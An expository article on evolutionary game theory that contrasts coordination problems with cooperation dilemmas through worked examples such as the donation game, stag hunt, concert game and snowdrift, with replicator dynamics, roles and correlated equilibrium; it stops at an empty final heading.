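# Coordination problems and cooperation dilemmas in evolutionary game theory: why several good outcomes change which mechanisms work

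## Games played by evolving populations

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. It grew out of classical game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with rational individuals who each try to choose well against the rest. In the evolutionary version, players do not reason about their choices. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes populations in which each player has a strategy and strategies with high payoffs spread. Because payoffs depend on the mixture of strategies, each change in the mixture also changes the payoffs.

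Evolutionary game theory took shape around the question of why animals hold back in fights. Males of many snake species, for example, wrestle each other without using their fangs. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) showed that such restraint can benefit the individual animal, whereas biologists had previously explained it by the good of the species. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers later used the field's methods to study human customs.

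Much of the work since then has studied cooperation dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) pointed out that games that look easier have received much less attention. These include coordination problems, which have more than one stable outcome and in which players do well only if their choices fit together. The same notation covers both kinds of game.

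### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

Suppose two players meet and each chooses A or B. A payoff matrix lists what a player earns for each combination, with the player's own choice in the rows and the partner's in the columns:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | a | b |
| **Play B** | c | d |

When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player earns b and the B-player earns c. These payoffs represent offspring in biology and, in human settings, whatever makes a person worth copying. Both players face the same table, so it doesn't matter who is "player one".

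A best reply is the choice that earns the most against a given choice by the partner. Finding it means comparing two payoffs in the same column: a with c if the partner plays A, and b with d if the partner plays B. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone's choice is a best reply to everyone else's, so no player gains by changing alone. The outcome can still be one where all the players would do better if they changed together.

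An equilibrium is strict if a player who changes strategy alone does worse. If the player breaks even, the population may not stay at the equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players earn 2 each if both choose the first of two strategies and 1 each otherwise. Everyone using the second strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a lone switcher still earns 1. Once two switchers happen to meet, they earn 2 each and their strategy starts to spread.

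Maynard Smith and Price wanted a notion of stability that rules this out, and their answer was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once common, cannot be invaded by a small number of players using another. Write π(I | J) for the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

- π(I | I) > π(J | I), so the newcomer does worse against the residents than the residents do against each other; or
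- π(I | I) = π(J | I) and π(I | J) > π(J | J), so the newcomer ties against residents but does worse than they do when the opponent is a newcomer.

A rare newcomer meets almost nobody but residents, so the first comparison normally decides whether it can spread, and the second breaks ties. Every strict Nash equilibrium strategy is an ESS, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy. In the two-by-two table, A is therefore an ESS whenever a > c, and B whenever d > b. Taylor and Nowak (2007) caution in *Transforming the Dilemma* that this holds for a very large population in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. In a small population, selection may fail to protect an ESS.

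### The replicator equation

An ESS test shows whether a population stays where it is, but predicting where it goes from another starting point requires a rule of motion. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) introduced the rule still most widely used, later named the replicator equation. It assumes that the number of players using each strategy grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff. It follows that a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in the population.

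With two strategies, let x be the share of A-players. If players meet at random, the average payoffs are

$$f_A = ax + b(1-x), \qquad f_B = cx + d(1-x),$$

and the population average is $\bar f = x f_A + (1-x) f_B$. The replicator equation says

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(f_A - \bar f) = x(1-x)(f_A - f_B).$$

The factor x(1 − x) is zero at both ends, so a strategy that nobody uses cannot appear from nowhere, and a rare strategy changes its share slowly. The direction of change depends only on the sign of $f_A - f_B$. Substituting the payoffs gives

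$$f_A - f_B = (a-b-c+d)\,x - (d-b),$$

which is zero at

$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{a-b-c+d}.$$

This is the interior rest point, the mixture at which both strategies earn the same and the shares stop moving. It only means something if it lies between 0 and 1. The payoff difference is a straight line in x that runs from b − d (when everybody plays B) to a − c (when everybody plays A), so it crosses zero inside the interval exactly when those two numbers have opposite signs. Leaving ties aside, that allows four kinds of game:

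| Payoffs | What happens |
|---|---|
| a > c and b > d | A dominates: it takes over from any mixture that contains it |
| a < c and b < d | B dominates and takes over |
| a > c and b < d | Both ends are stable; x* is unstable and divides them |
| a < c and b > d | Neither end is stable; the population settles at the mixture x* |

The dominant strategy in a game can be to cooperate. In Skyrms's game Prisoner's Delight, two men in a rowing boat each have their own pair of oars and want to reach dinner across the lake. Each prefers to row whatever the other does, so cooperation takes over the population.

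When both ends are stable, the starting mixture decides which one the population reaches. The starting mixtures that lead to a given stable state form its basin of attraction, and x* is the border between the two basins. All-A and all-B are then both ESSs, but a large enough group of newcomers can still overturn either one. Hofbauer and Sigmund call the share of newcomers needed to do this the invasion barrier.

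The Hawk–Dove game, the best-known model to come out of Maynard Smith and Price's work, has a stable mixture of strategies. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses C, Doves retreat from Hawks, and two Doves share the resource. If C is larger than V, the stable share of Hawks is x* = V/C, which falls as C rises. Hawk–Dove is an anti-coordination game, in which the best reply to each action is the other action.

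None of this requires genes. Taylor and Jonker already allowed for individuals either having offspring who behave as they do or switching to strategies that are doing well. The switching rule can be quite crude. For example, each player might now and then pick someone at random, compare latest payoffs and, if the other person did better, copy that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule yields the replicator equation. It does so because A-players and B-players meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and in those meetings the switches to A minus the switches to B are, on average, proportional to $f_A - f_B$.

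With only two strategies, the ESS test and the replicator equation identify the same states as stable. With three or more, their results can differ, and a population may cycle endlessly, as in rock–paper–scissors.

A more serious limitation is that the equation assumes the game is the only source of differences in reproduction. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, argue that biologists have applied it to many systems where this is doubtful. In one of their examples, the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defectors drive out cooperators when both types would grow at rate 1 on their own. If the cooperators' own growth rate is raised to 1.5 and the payoffs stay the same, the two types coexist. So the four outcomes in the table are safe predictions for types that differ only in how they play. That assumption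 is reasonable for customs that people copy from one another, but riskier for two strains of bacteria, for example.

### Three games with numbers

**The donation game.** Each player can help the other. Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 3.

| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Don't help** | 3 | 0 |

These payoffs have standard letters: T = 3 is the temptation to defect on a helper, R = 2 is the reward for mutual help, P = 0 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = −1 is the payoff of the "sucker" who helps and gets nothing back. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The donation game is a simple version in which one cost and one benefit determine all four payoffs.

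With a share x of helpers, helping earns 3x − 1 and not helping earns 3x. Not helping earns 1 more at every x, because a player saves the cost of helping whether or not the partner helps. Taylor and Nowak call this property "equal gains from switching". It makes the denominator of x* zero, so there is no interior rest point. All-help is an unstable rest point and all-defect is a stable one.

The ratio of helpers to defectors shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, so a population that starts with 99% helpers has 1% left after about nine units. The average payoff, 2x, falls from nearly 2 to nearly 0 over that time. Defectors always earn more than helpers, but both earn less as helpers become rarer.

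The **stag hunt** comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters who keep to their posts can bring down a deer together, but each may be tempted to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) makes a hare worth 3, and anyone can catch one alone. Two stag hunters get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
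| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Stag is the best reply to stag, and hare to hare, so both ends are stable. If x is the share of stag hunters, hunting stag earns 4x and hunting hare earns 3, and the two are equal at

$$x^* = \frac{3-0}{4-0-3+3} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

At 80% stag hunters, stag earns 3.2 and spreads. At 70% it earns 2.8 and dies out. The basin of attraction of all-hare covers three quarters of the possible starting points. The invasion barrier is therefore a quarter of the population for hare hunters entering all-stag, and three quarters for stag hunters entering all-hare. Hare is also risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to do either. Under the replicator equation, a population near all-hare cannot reach all-stag, which is the transition Skyrms asked about.

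**The concert game.** Two friends want to spend an evening together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The University of Toronto's *Bach or Stravinsky?* tells the story in this form, and older texts know the game as the battle of the sexes. Either friend would sooner sit through the other's favourite in company than hear their own alone. With the usual numbers, which appear in ProofWiki's *Solution to Bach or Stravinsky?*, going together is worth 2 to the friend whose favourite it is and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth 0 to both. Each cell below gives the Bach lover's payoff and then the Stravinsky lover's:

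| | Stravinsky lover goes to Bach | Stravinsky lover goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach lover goes to Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach lover goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both friends going to Bach is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. The friends rank these equilibria differently, so this is a coordination game with conflicting preferences.

The table doesn't fit the replicator equation, which requires interchangeable players, because "go to Bach" means going to the favourite concert for one player and making a concession for the other. Defining the actions by each player's own preference solves this. Insisting means going to one's own favourite concert, and accommodating means going to the other player's. Two insisters end up at different concerts, and so do two accommodators. The players meet only when one insists and the other accommodates.

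| | Partner insists | Partner accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0 | 2 |
| **Accommodate** | 1 | 0 |

Now both players face the same table, and the two equilibria are still there: one friend insists while the other accommodates, or the reverse. But getting to the same concert now takes different actions, so in this form the concert game is an anti-coordination game like Hawk–Dove. Neither action is a best reply to itself, and neither is an ESS. With a share x of insisters, insisting earns 2(1 − x) and accommodating earns x, which gives

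$$x^* = \frac{0-2}{0-2-1+0} = \frac{2}{3},$$

a stable mixture of two insisters to every accommodator.

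## What separates a coordination problem from a cooperation dilemma

The donation game has one stable outcome, and both players would gladly leave it together. The concert game has two, and the friends disagree about which is better. Four questions bring out the difference:

- Is the good outcome stable once the players reach it?
- How many stable outcomes are there?
- How many of the stable outcomes are good?
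- Do the players rank the stable outcomes alike?

An outcome here is what a pair of players does, such as "one insists and the other accommodates". It is stable if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who changes alone does worse. It is good if no other outcome is better for both players. A good outcome can be unfair. If only one player helps in the donation game, the helper gets −1 and the partner gets 3, but the outcome still counts as good because no other outcome gives the partner more.

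Two more games are useful for comparison. In the driving game, two drivers approach each other and each keeps left or right. Both earn 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. The snowdrift game, as *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* sets it out, has two people in a car stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each of them. Clearing the snow costs c, which is less than b, and they split that cost if both shovel. With b = 4 and c = 2, the payoffs are:

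| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | 3 | 2 |
| **Stay in the car** | 4 | 0 |

In the snowdrift game, each driver's best reply is to shovel if the other stays in the car and to stay in the car if the other shovels. This makes it an anti-coordination game, like Hawk–Dove.

| Game | Is the good outcome stable? | Stable outcomes | Good ones among them | Do players rank them alike? |
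|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | No | 1 (neither helps) | 0 | Only one to rank |
| Stag hunt | Yes | 2 (both stag, both hare) | 1 | Yes, both prefer stag |
| Snowdrift | Yes if one shovels, no if both do | 2 (either one shovels alone) | 2 | No, each wants the other to shovel |
| Driving | Yes | 2 (both left, both right) | 2 | Yes, they are equally good |
| Concert game | Yes | 2 (both at Bach, both at Stravinsky) | 2 | No |

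A pair that reaches mutual help in the donation game won't stay there, because each player gains by no longer helping. In the stag hunt, the difficulty is reaching mutual cooperation, since a pair that gets there will stay. Drivers choosing a side of the road only need to match, whereas the two friends must match and also settle who gets the better evening. Snowdrift is harder to classify. As in the donation game, self-interest undoes the good outcome in which both players shovel, but the players may then end up at another good outcome, in which only one shovels.

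Two comparisons between payoffs explain why the good outcome fails to hold or is hard to reach. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) calls T > R "greed", where a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and P > S "fear", where a player facing a defector is better off defecting too. The donation game has both. The stag hunt has only fear (3 against 0), and snowdrift has only greed (4 against 3). Driving and the concert game don't fit this scheme because neither has an action that can properly be called "cooperate". Keeping left isn't more cooperative than keeping right, and a friend who insists on Bach isn't defecting in the ordinary sense, since the pair needs one friend to insist if the other accommodates.

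### Dawkins's battle of the sexes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins used the concert game's older name, the battle of the sexes, for a quite different game about conflict over mating. Males are either faithful or philanderers. Females are either fast or coy, and coy females insist on a long courtship. Each parent gains 15 from a child, rearing the child lowers the parents' combined payoff by 20, and a long courtship lowers each partner's payoff by 3. Philanderers refuse to court and leave the female to bear the whole loss of 20 from rearing.

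Suppose that all males are philanderers and all females are fast. Each male earns 15 and each female earns −5. A coy female would do better, earning 0, because the philanderer would leave. Once females are coy, a philanderer also earns 0, but a faithful male earns 2, which is 15 minus 10 for his half of the rearing and 3 for courtship. Once males are faithful, a fast female earns 5 and a coy one earns 2. Once females are fast, a philanderer earns 15 and a faithful male earns 5, so the population returns to where it started.

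In each of the four combinations, one sex can gain by switching, so none is stable. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007), in *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, analysed a simplified version with payoffs of 1 and −1. Under the replicator equation, the four strategies rise and fall in frequency endlessly. In a finite population, chance eventually leaves only one type of male and one type of female, but the time this takes grows steeply with population size. Such results do not apply to the concert game, which has two stable outcomes, though they sometimes turn up in searches for work on it.

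### One good outcome or several

Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, argue that coordination is "more complex to achieve than cooperation" because it may have several desirable outcomes, whereas a cooperation dilemma has only one, mutual cooperation. They have in mind cases such as two firms that do best by adopting different technologies, although each would prefer the more profitable one. The paper classes the stag hunt and the game of chicken, which has the same order of payoffs as snowdrift, among games with a single desirable outcome.

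The argument works well for the donation game and the concert game. In the donation game, "Let's both help" is a complete proposal, and the only worry is whether the other player will keep to it. In the concert game, "Let's go together" doesn't settle which concert to attend, which is what the friends disagree about.

Having several good outcomes doesn't necessarily make a problem harder. Driving has two and is the easiest game in the table. If players copy strategies with higher payoffs, a population of drivers reaches one of the good outcomes from every starting mixture except an exact split. A population of stag hunters reaches the good outcome from a quarter of the possible starting mixtures, and a population playing the donation game never reaches mutual help from a mixture that contains defectors. The concert game is hard because the players rank its good outcomes differently.

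The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, like driving, but only one of them is good, so counting good outcomes sorts games differently from counting stable ones. Ogbo and colleagues are right that the hunters have nothing to negotiate. They don't need policing either, since nobody gains by leaving a successful stag hunt. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues report in *How individuals learn to take turns* that the usual list of four archetypal conflicts leaves out every symmetric game with a uniquely efficient equilibrium, including the stag hunt, on the grounds that such games are strategically trivial. That may be true for two people who can talk and reason about each other, but in an evolving population stag hunting can die out even when 70% hunt stag.

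In the standard snowdrift game, mutual cooperation is not the only desirable outcome, because the total payoff is the same whether one player shovels or both do. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2, for a total of 2b − c. If only one shovels, that player gets b − c and the other gets b, which also adds up to 2b − c. With the numbers above, the total is 6 in both cases. Hawk–Dove has the same property, since the total is V whether two Doves meet or a Hawk meets a Dove. Shovelling together is fairer in a single encounter, but over many snowfalls a pair that takes turns does equally well and shares the work just as evenly.

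If players have no way of telling who should shovel, the replicator equation takes the population to a mixture with two thirds shovellers. The average payoff there is 8/3, compared with 3 if everybody shovelled. Because a pair earns the same total whether one or both players shovel, all of that loss comes from the one pair in nine in which both stay in the car. Persuading everyone to shovel would remove the loss, and so would a rule that picks exactly one shoveller in each pair. The first remedy increases cooperation and the second improves coordination, but both raise the average to 3.

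The tie also depends on two people doing the job with the same total effort as one. If they get in each other's way, or if each has to do the whole job (as when two neighbours both spend an hour on hold to report the same power cut), one worker is better than two. Mutual cooperation is the single best outcome only if working together saves effort.

Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who take turns exploiting each other can earn more than two who always cooperate. This happens when T + S is larger than 2R, which the order T > R > P > S allows. Helbing and colleagues give two examples that differ only in the lone defector's payoff. In both, mutual cooperation pays 0, mutual defection pays −200 and the lone cooperator gets −300. If the lone defector gets 100, taking turns gives each player an average of −100 per round, which is worse than the 0 from steady cooperation. If the lone defector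 gets 500, the average rises to 100, and taking turns is better.

Many authors define their games in a way that excludes cases where S + T is at least 2R. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* includes 2R > S + T in its definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* includes it in its definition of a social dilemma. Under the second definition, the stag hunt is a social dilemma but standard snowdrift isn't, because its S + T equals 2R. These cases are also easy to miss when authors write payoffs as ranks from 1 to 4, as Helbing and colleagues point out. A Prisoner's Dilemma then always has S + T = 5 and 2R = 6.

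The claim that cooperation dilemmas have one desirable outcome depends partly on how people define them. A more reliable difference is whether the good outcome is stable once the players reach it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where alternating is best, the players face both problems at once. Each has an incentive to defect when it is their turn to be exploited, and each would prefer the other to be exploited first.

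### Older ways of drawing the line

Game theorists separated these problems long before the evolutionary work, though not all in the same place. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used "coordination game" only for games in which the players' interests coincide perfectly. At the other extreme he put pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. He called everything in between a bargaining or mixed-motive game, in which the players are partly partners and partly competitors. Driving is a coordination game by this definition. The concert game and the Prisoner's Dilemma both have mixed motives, so Schelling's classification groups together the two games that Ogbo and colleagues most want to keep apart.

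Schelling had good reason to put pure coordination in its own category, because players solve it with information that the payoffs don't contain. People asked to name any positive number often chose 3, 7, 13 or 100, but when they were trying to name the same number as everyone else, most chose 1. All matching choices were worth the same, but 1 stood out as the smallest. Such clues can't help players cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who correctly predicts the other's choice still does better by defecting.

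In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit matched three kinds of social norm to three kinds of situation, including Prisoner's Dilemmas and coordination problems. *Where Do Norms Come From?* (Sunstein, 2016) reviews her examples. Norms of paying taxes and keeping promises address Prisoner's Dilemmas, and such norms need sanctions, especially in large and shifting groups. Norms about dress, money and which side of the road to drive on address coordination problems. She also allowed for less pure coordination problems, in which one person would find a different meeting place slightly easier but both care more about meeting than about where they meet.

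Ullmann-Margalit's remaining category, norms of partiality, covers situations that already favour one party. Neither side can improve its absolute position by changing alone, but the disadvantaged side can narrow the gap by accepting a loss itself, as workers do when they strike. She thought that norms of property and inheritance protect such arrangements. Sunstein finds her account of the other two categories broadly convincing but thinks this one leaves many questions open.

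The concert game closely fits Ullmann-Margalit's description of a partiality situation. If the friends always go to Bach, the Bach lover gets 2 and the Stravinsky lover gets 1. If the Stravinsky lover goes alone to the other concert, both get 0, so the Stravinsky lover loses 1 and the inequality disappears. Once the friends have a habit, the game is both a coordination problem and a problem of entrenched advantage, so her categories overlap more than they appear to in her examples.

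In a review of the book, the philosopher Adrian Piper (1988) objected that norms remove these problems rather than solve them. A player who has come to value honour for its own sake no longer has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and drivers who already have a traffic law have no coordination problem left to solve. On Piper's view, people solve a coordination problem by relying on some fact they both notice, and the norm is only the habit that follows. For example, if a phone call drops and you know that the other person has arthritic hands, you call back and they wait.

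Evolutionary game theory answers this objection for coordination problems. If 51% of drivers keep left, keeping left has a slightly higher payoff, and imitation leads everyone to keep left. Nobody has to notice anything special about the left, and no law has to exist beforehand. The norm emerges from the problem in the sense that Piper found lacking. The objection still holds for the donation game, because even a population with 99% helpers ends up with none. For helping to survive, something has to change the game by altering the payoffs, who meets whom, or what players know about each other.

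### Enforcement and choice

In political science, Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) applied the distinction to regimes, the arrangements through which states make decisions jointly. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, states want an outcome that their separate choices won't produce, so they need formal arrangements to detect cheating and secure compliance. In a dilemma of common aversions, such as the concert game, they want to avoid a particular outcome but disagree about which alternative is best. A convention is enough in this case, because coordination is self-enforcing.

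Stein calls an arrangement "self-enforcing" only if breaking it immediately harms whoever breaks it, and the harm comes from the breach itself, not from what others do in response. Driving on the agreed side of the road meets this condition, but cooperation kept up for fear of retaliation next week doesn't. This is the same property as strict Nash equilibrium in a single encounter, so Stein's split follows the first question in the list above.

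Stein thought that chicken was both a coordination problem and a cooperation dilemma. The players can coordinate on one of the two equilibria, or they can collaborate on the compromise that is second best for each. The compromise is efficient, but it needs assurances against defection, and Stein's example of such an arrangement is no-fault insurance. The payoffs in snowdrift fit this view, since having one player shovel is stable, while having both shovel is equally efficient but must be enforced.

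The philosopher David Lewis used a stricter definition, which Stein discusses but does not adopt. For Lewis, a coordination problem needs at least two equilibria from which nobody, by changing alone, could make *anyone* better off. Driving and the concert game meet this condition. Chicken does not, since the player who holds out could help the other by giving way. Whether the stag hunt does depends on its payoffs. In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does, so both hunting hare meets Lewis's condition. But if two hare hunters compete a little and get 2.9 each, while one alone still gets 3, a hare hunter who switches to stag makes the other better off, and the game is no longer a coordination problem for Lewis. Evolving populations would still behave almost identically in the two games, because the border between the basins of attraction moves only from 75% stag hunters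 to about 74%.

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued against treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the single model of collective action. Snidal compared it with the coordination game under more strategies, more players, repeated play and unequal power, and found that the two games have different consequences for how formal, stable and adaptable a regime will be. Snidal presented the coordination model as a supplement to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

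In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) raised the main objection to sorting real situations this way. Two states that want to limit their weapons can write the treaty in many ways, and they will disagree about which is best. Fearon calls this a bargaining problem, in which all parties prefer any of several self-enforcing agreements to no agreement but rank them differently. After the states choose a treaty, each may be tempted to cheat on it, which is an enforcement problem. Asking whether arms control is a coordination problem or a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a mistake, because the states usually face one and then the other. Only a few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, largely enforce themselves.

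Fearon's model shows why it is risky to study the two stages separately. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of future retaliation makes a treaty easier to enforce. It also makes holding out for better terms more worthwhile, because the winner will enjoy those terms for longer, and so agreement may take longer to reach. Snidal had considered a similar effect and expected the stability of coordination to outweigh it in most cases. The disagreement is about how much the stakes of the choice grow when the arrangement lasts. (Fearon also notes that indefinite repetition gives almost any game with mixed motives several self-enforcing outcomes, even the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

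Similarly, farmers who share an irrigation channel have to get everyone to help clean it, which is close to a donation game, and settle whose field gets water first, which is closer to a concert game. The four questions apply to each decision separately, and a custom that keeps the channel clean may not help settle the order of watering.

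## Evolution when players want different outcomes

In the concert game, the same payoffs can lead an evolving population to different outcomes, depending on whether players can tell each other apart. If they can't, the population can stay in a mixture where more than half of all pairs spend the evening apart. If they can, it can reach a convention under which every pair meets.

### One population

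Suppose that everybody belongs to one population and that chance brings together pairs with different favourites. People copy whoever did well, whichever concert that person preferred, so a Bach lover may take up insisting after seeing a Stravinsky lover do well by it. The share of insisters, x, is then the same among Bach lovers and Stravinsky lovers. With the payoffs already given, the replicator equation is

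$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2-3x).$$

Any population that starts with both actions settles at the 2/3 insisters found earlier. A pair then meets only if one player insists and the other accommodates, which happens in 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 of pairs. Both players insist in another 4/9 of pairs, and both accommodate in the remaining 1/9. A pair that meets earns 3 in total, an average of 1.5 per player, so the population's average payoff is 4/9 × 1.5 = 2/3.

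Under a convention, one player gets 2 and the other gets 1, so even the player who always gives way does better than anyone in the mixture. At the rest point, accommodators and insisters earn the same average payoff. An accommodator gets 1 if the partner insists and 0 otherwise, so this average is below 1 as long as some partners accommodate.

The result also holds if going out alone has some value. In the game in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, 2020), each friend gets 2 if both insist and 1 if both accommodate. If they meet, the insister gets 4 and the accommodator gets 3. Three quarters of the population then insist, and pairs meet only 3/8 of the time. The average payoff is 2.5, again less than the 3 that the accommodator gets under a convention.

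No other mixture would help much. The average payoff in the original game is 3x(1 − x), which peaks at 3/4 when half the population insists. That mixture wouldn't last, because insisters would earn 1 and accommodators only 1/2. The two members of a pair need to act differently, and in this population they do so only by chance.

### Two populations

Now suppose that Bach lovers copy only Bach lovers and Stravinsky lovers copy only Stravinsky lovers. Let p be the share of Bach lovers who insist and q the share of Stravinsky lovers who insist. A Bach lover earns 2(1 − q) by insisting and q by accommodating, and the same holds for a Stravinsky lover with p in place of q. The replicator equations are

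$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2-3q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(2-3p).$$

Each population's direction of change depends only on what the other population is doing. There is still a rest point at p = q = 2/3, but it is no longer stable. To see why, let u and v be small deviations of p and q from 2/3. The equations are then approximately

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\tfrac{2}{3}v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -\tfrac{2}{3}u.$$

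The sum u + v shrinks and the difference u − v grows, both at a rate of 2/3. The rest point is therefore a saddle, meaning that it attracts along one direction and repels along another. If both groups insist too much by the same small amount, both drift back to the rest point. But if Bach lovers insist slightly more than Stravinsky lovers, the gap nearly doubles in each unit of time.

In a single population, p always equals q, so movement is only along the direction in which the saddle attracts. The same mixture is therefore stable.

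With two populations, the line p = q is the border between two basins of attraction. If p starts out larger, everyone ends up going to Bach, and if q does, everyone ends up going to Stravinsky. For example, if 60% of Bach lovers and 50% of Stravinsky lovers insist, both groups insist more at first. Once more than two thirds of the Bach lovers insist, accommodating pays better for the Stravinsky lovers, and they give way until every pair goes to Bach. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, find the same pattern with payoffs of 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, which put the unstable point at 3/5.

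*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested both predictions on students. At every mixture, the payoff advantage of Hawk over Dove in its Hawk–Dove game was three times that of insisting over accommodating in the concert game, so under the replicator equation the two games follow the same paths, with Hawk–Dove moving three times as fast. Groups of 12 students (10 in one session) chose between two neutrally labelled actions and could switch at any moment during two-minute periods. In half the periods, each student played against everyone else. In the other half, the students were split into two groups without knowing it, and each played only against the other group.

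When everyone played everyone, the share of Hawks reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. The students earned 55% of the highest possible total. With two groups, the shares of Hawks moved apart until they differed by about 60 percentage points, and earnings rose to 77%. One or two students in the more Dove-like group typically still played Hawk at the end.

The starting point mattered less than the replicator equation predicts. The software randomly assigned everyone's first action in each period. If this put one group above two thirds Hawks and the other below, as in the previous period's outcome, that outcome returned about 90% of the time. If it reversed the groups, either outcome was about equally likely. When both groups started on the same side of two thirds, which group had more Hawks made no detectable difference, and the students usually returned to the previous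 outcome. They apparently remembered the previous period, and the replicator equation does not include memory.

### What a visible role adds

The conventions don't require separate populations. They also appear in a single population if the two members of each pair have visibly different roles.

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) developed this idea for animals that fight over resources. The animals may differ in some way, such as which one found the resource first. Maynard Smith and Parker called such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither the value of winning nor the chance of winning a fight. A strategy can then specify what to do in each role. In the Hawk–Dove game, "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder", which biologists call the bourgeois strategy, is an ESS when the harm from injury exceeds the value of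 the resource. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real difference between two animals is completely uncorrelated, but argued that a difference can settle a contest without affecting the value or chance of winning.

Something similar works for the concert game. Suppose that one friend in each pair texts first, and that everyone is equally likely to be the one who does. If everybody else insists after texting first and accommodates otherwise, the possible strategies earn the following:

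| Strategy | Payoff when texting first | Payoff when texting second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist if first, accommodate if second | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always insist | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always accommodate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accommodate if first, insist if second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who departs from the common rule does worse, so the rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). The opposite rule, in which the friend who texts second insists, is an ESS for the same reason.

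The mixture with 2/3 insisters is no longer an ESS. A few newcomers who follow the texting rule earn 2/3 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other. But newcomers average 1.5 against each other, while residents average only 5/6 against newcomers. The residents therefore fail the second part of the ESS test, and the rule spreads.

Adding the same label to the donation game changes nothing. Let p be the share of helpers among those who text first and q the share among those who text second. Not helping earns 1 more in either role, whatever the partner does, so

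$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -q(1-q).$$

These equations are independent of each other, and both shares fall to zero. The label lets a player predict the partner's action, but the best reply is the same whether the partner helps or defects. The prediction is useful only if the best reply depends on the partner's action, as in the concert game.

### Correlated equilibrium

Roles are one example of correlated equilibrium, a more general idea that the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Players receive signals that are statistically linked, and each player has a rule for acting on their own signal. The rules form an equilibrium if nobody gains by breaking their rule while the others follow theirs. The usual example is a traffic light, where a driver who sees red expects the cross traffic to have green and so prefers to stop.

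The two friends could toss a coin and go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. On tails, the Bach lover expects the other friend to go to Stravinsky, so going along earns 1 instead of 0. Over many evenings, each friend averages 1.5, so they earn the same total as under a fixed convention but share it equally.

In some games, players can do better if the signals leave them a little uncertain. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel analyses the game of chicken as two drivers approaching a crossroads. With standard payoffs, both get 3 if both stop and 0 if neither does. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.5. Without signals, the stable mixture has two thirds of drivers stopping and an average payoff of 2.33. A light that always lets exactly one driver go yields only 2.25, because it prevents both from stopping.

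Suppose that both drivers see red a third of the time, that otherwise one sees red and the other green, and that each sees only their own light. The average payoff rises to 2.5. When a driver sees red, the other driver's light is equally likely to be red or green. Stopping earns 2 on average and going earns 1.75, so it is better to stop. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, and goes. In the concert game, two accommodators get nothing, so this kind of uncertainty has no benefit, and under the best signal exactly one player always insists.

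### Where the roles come from

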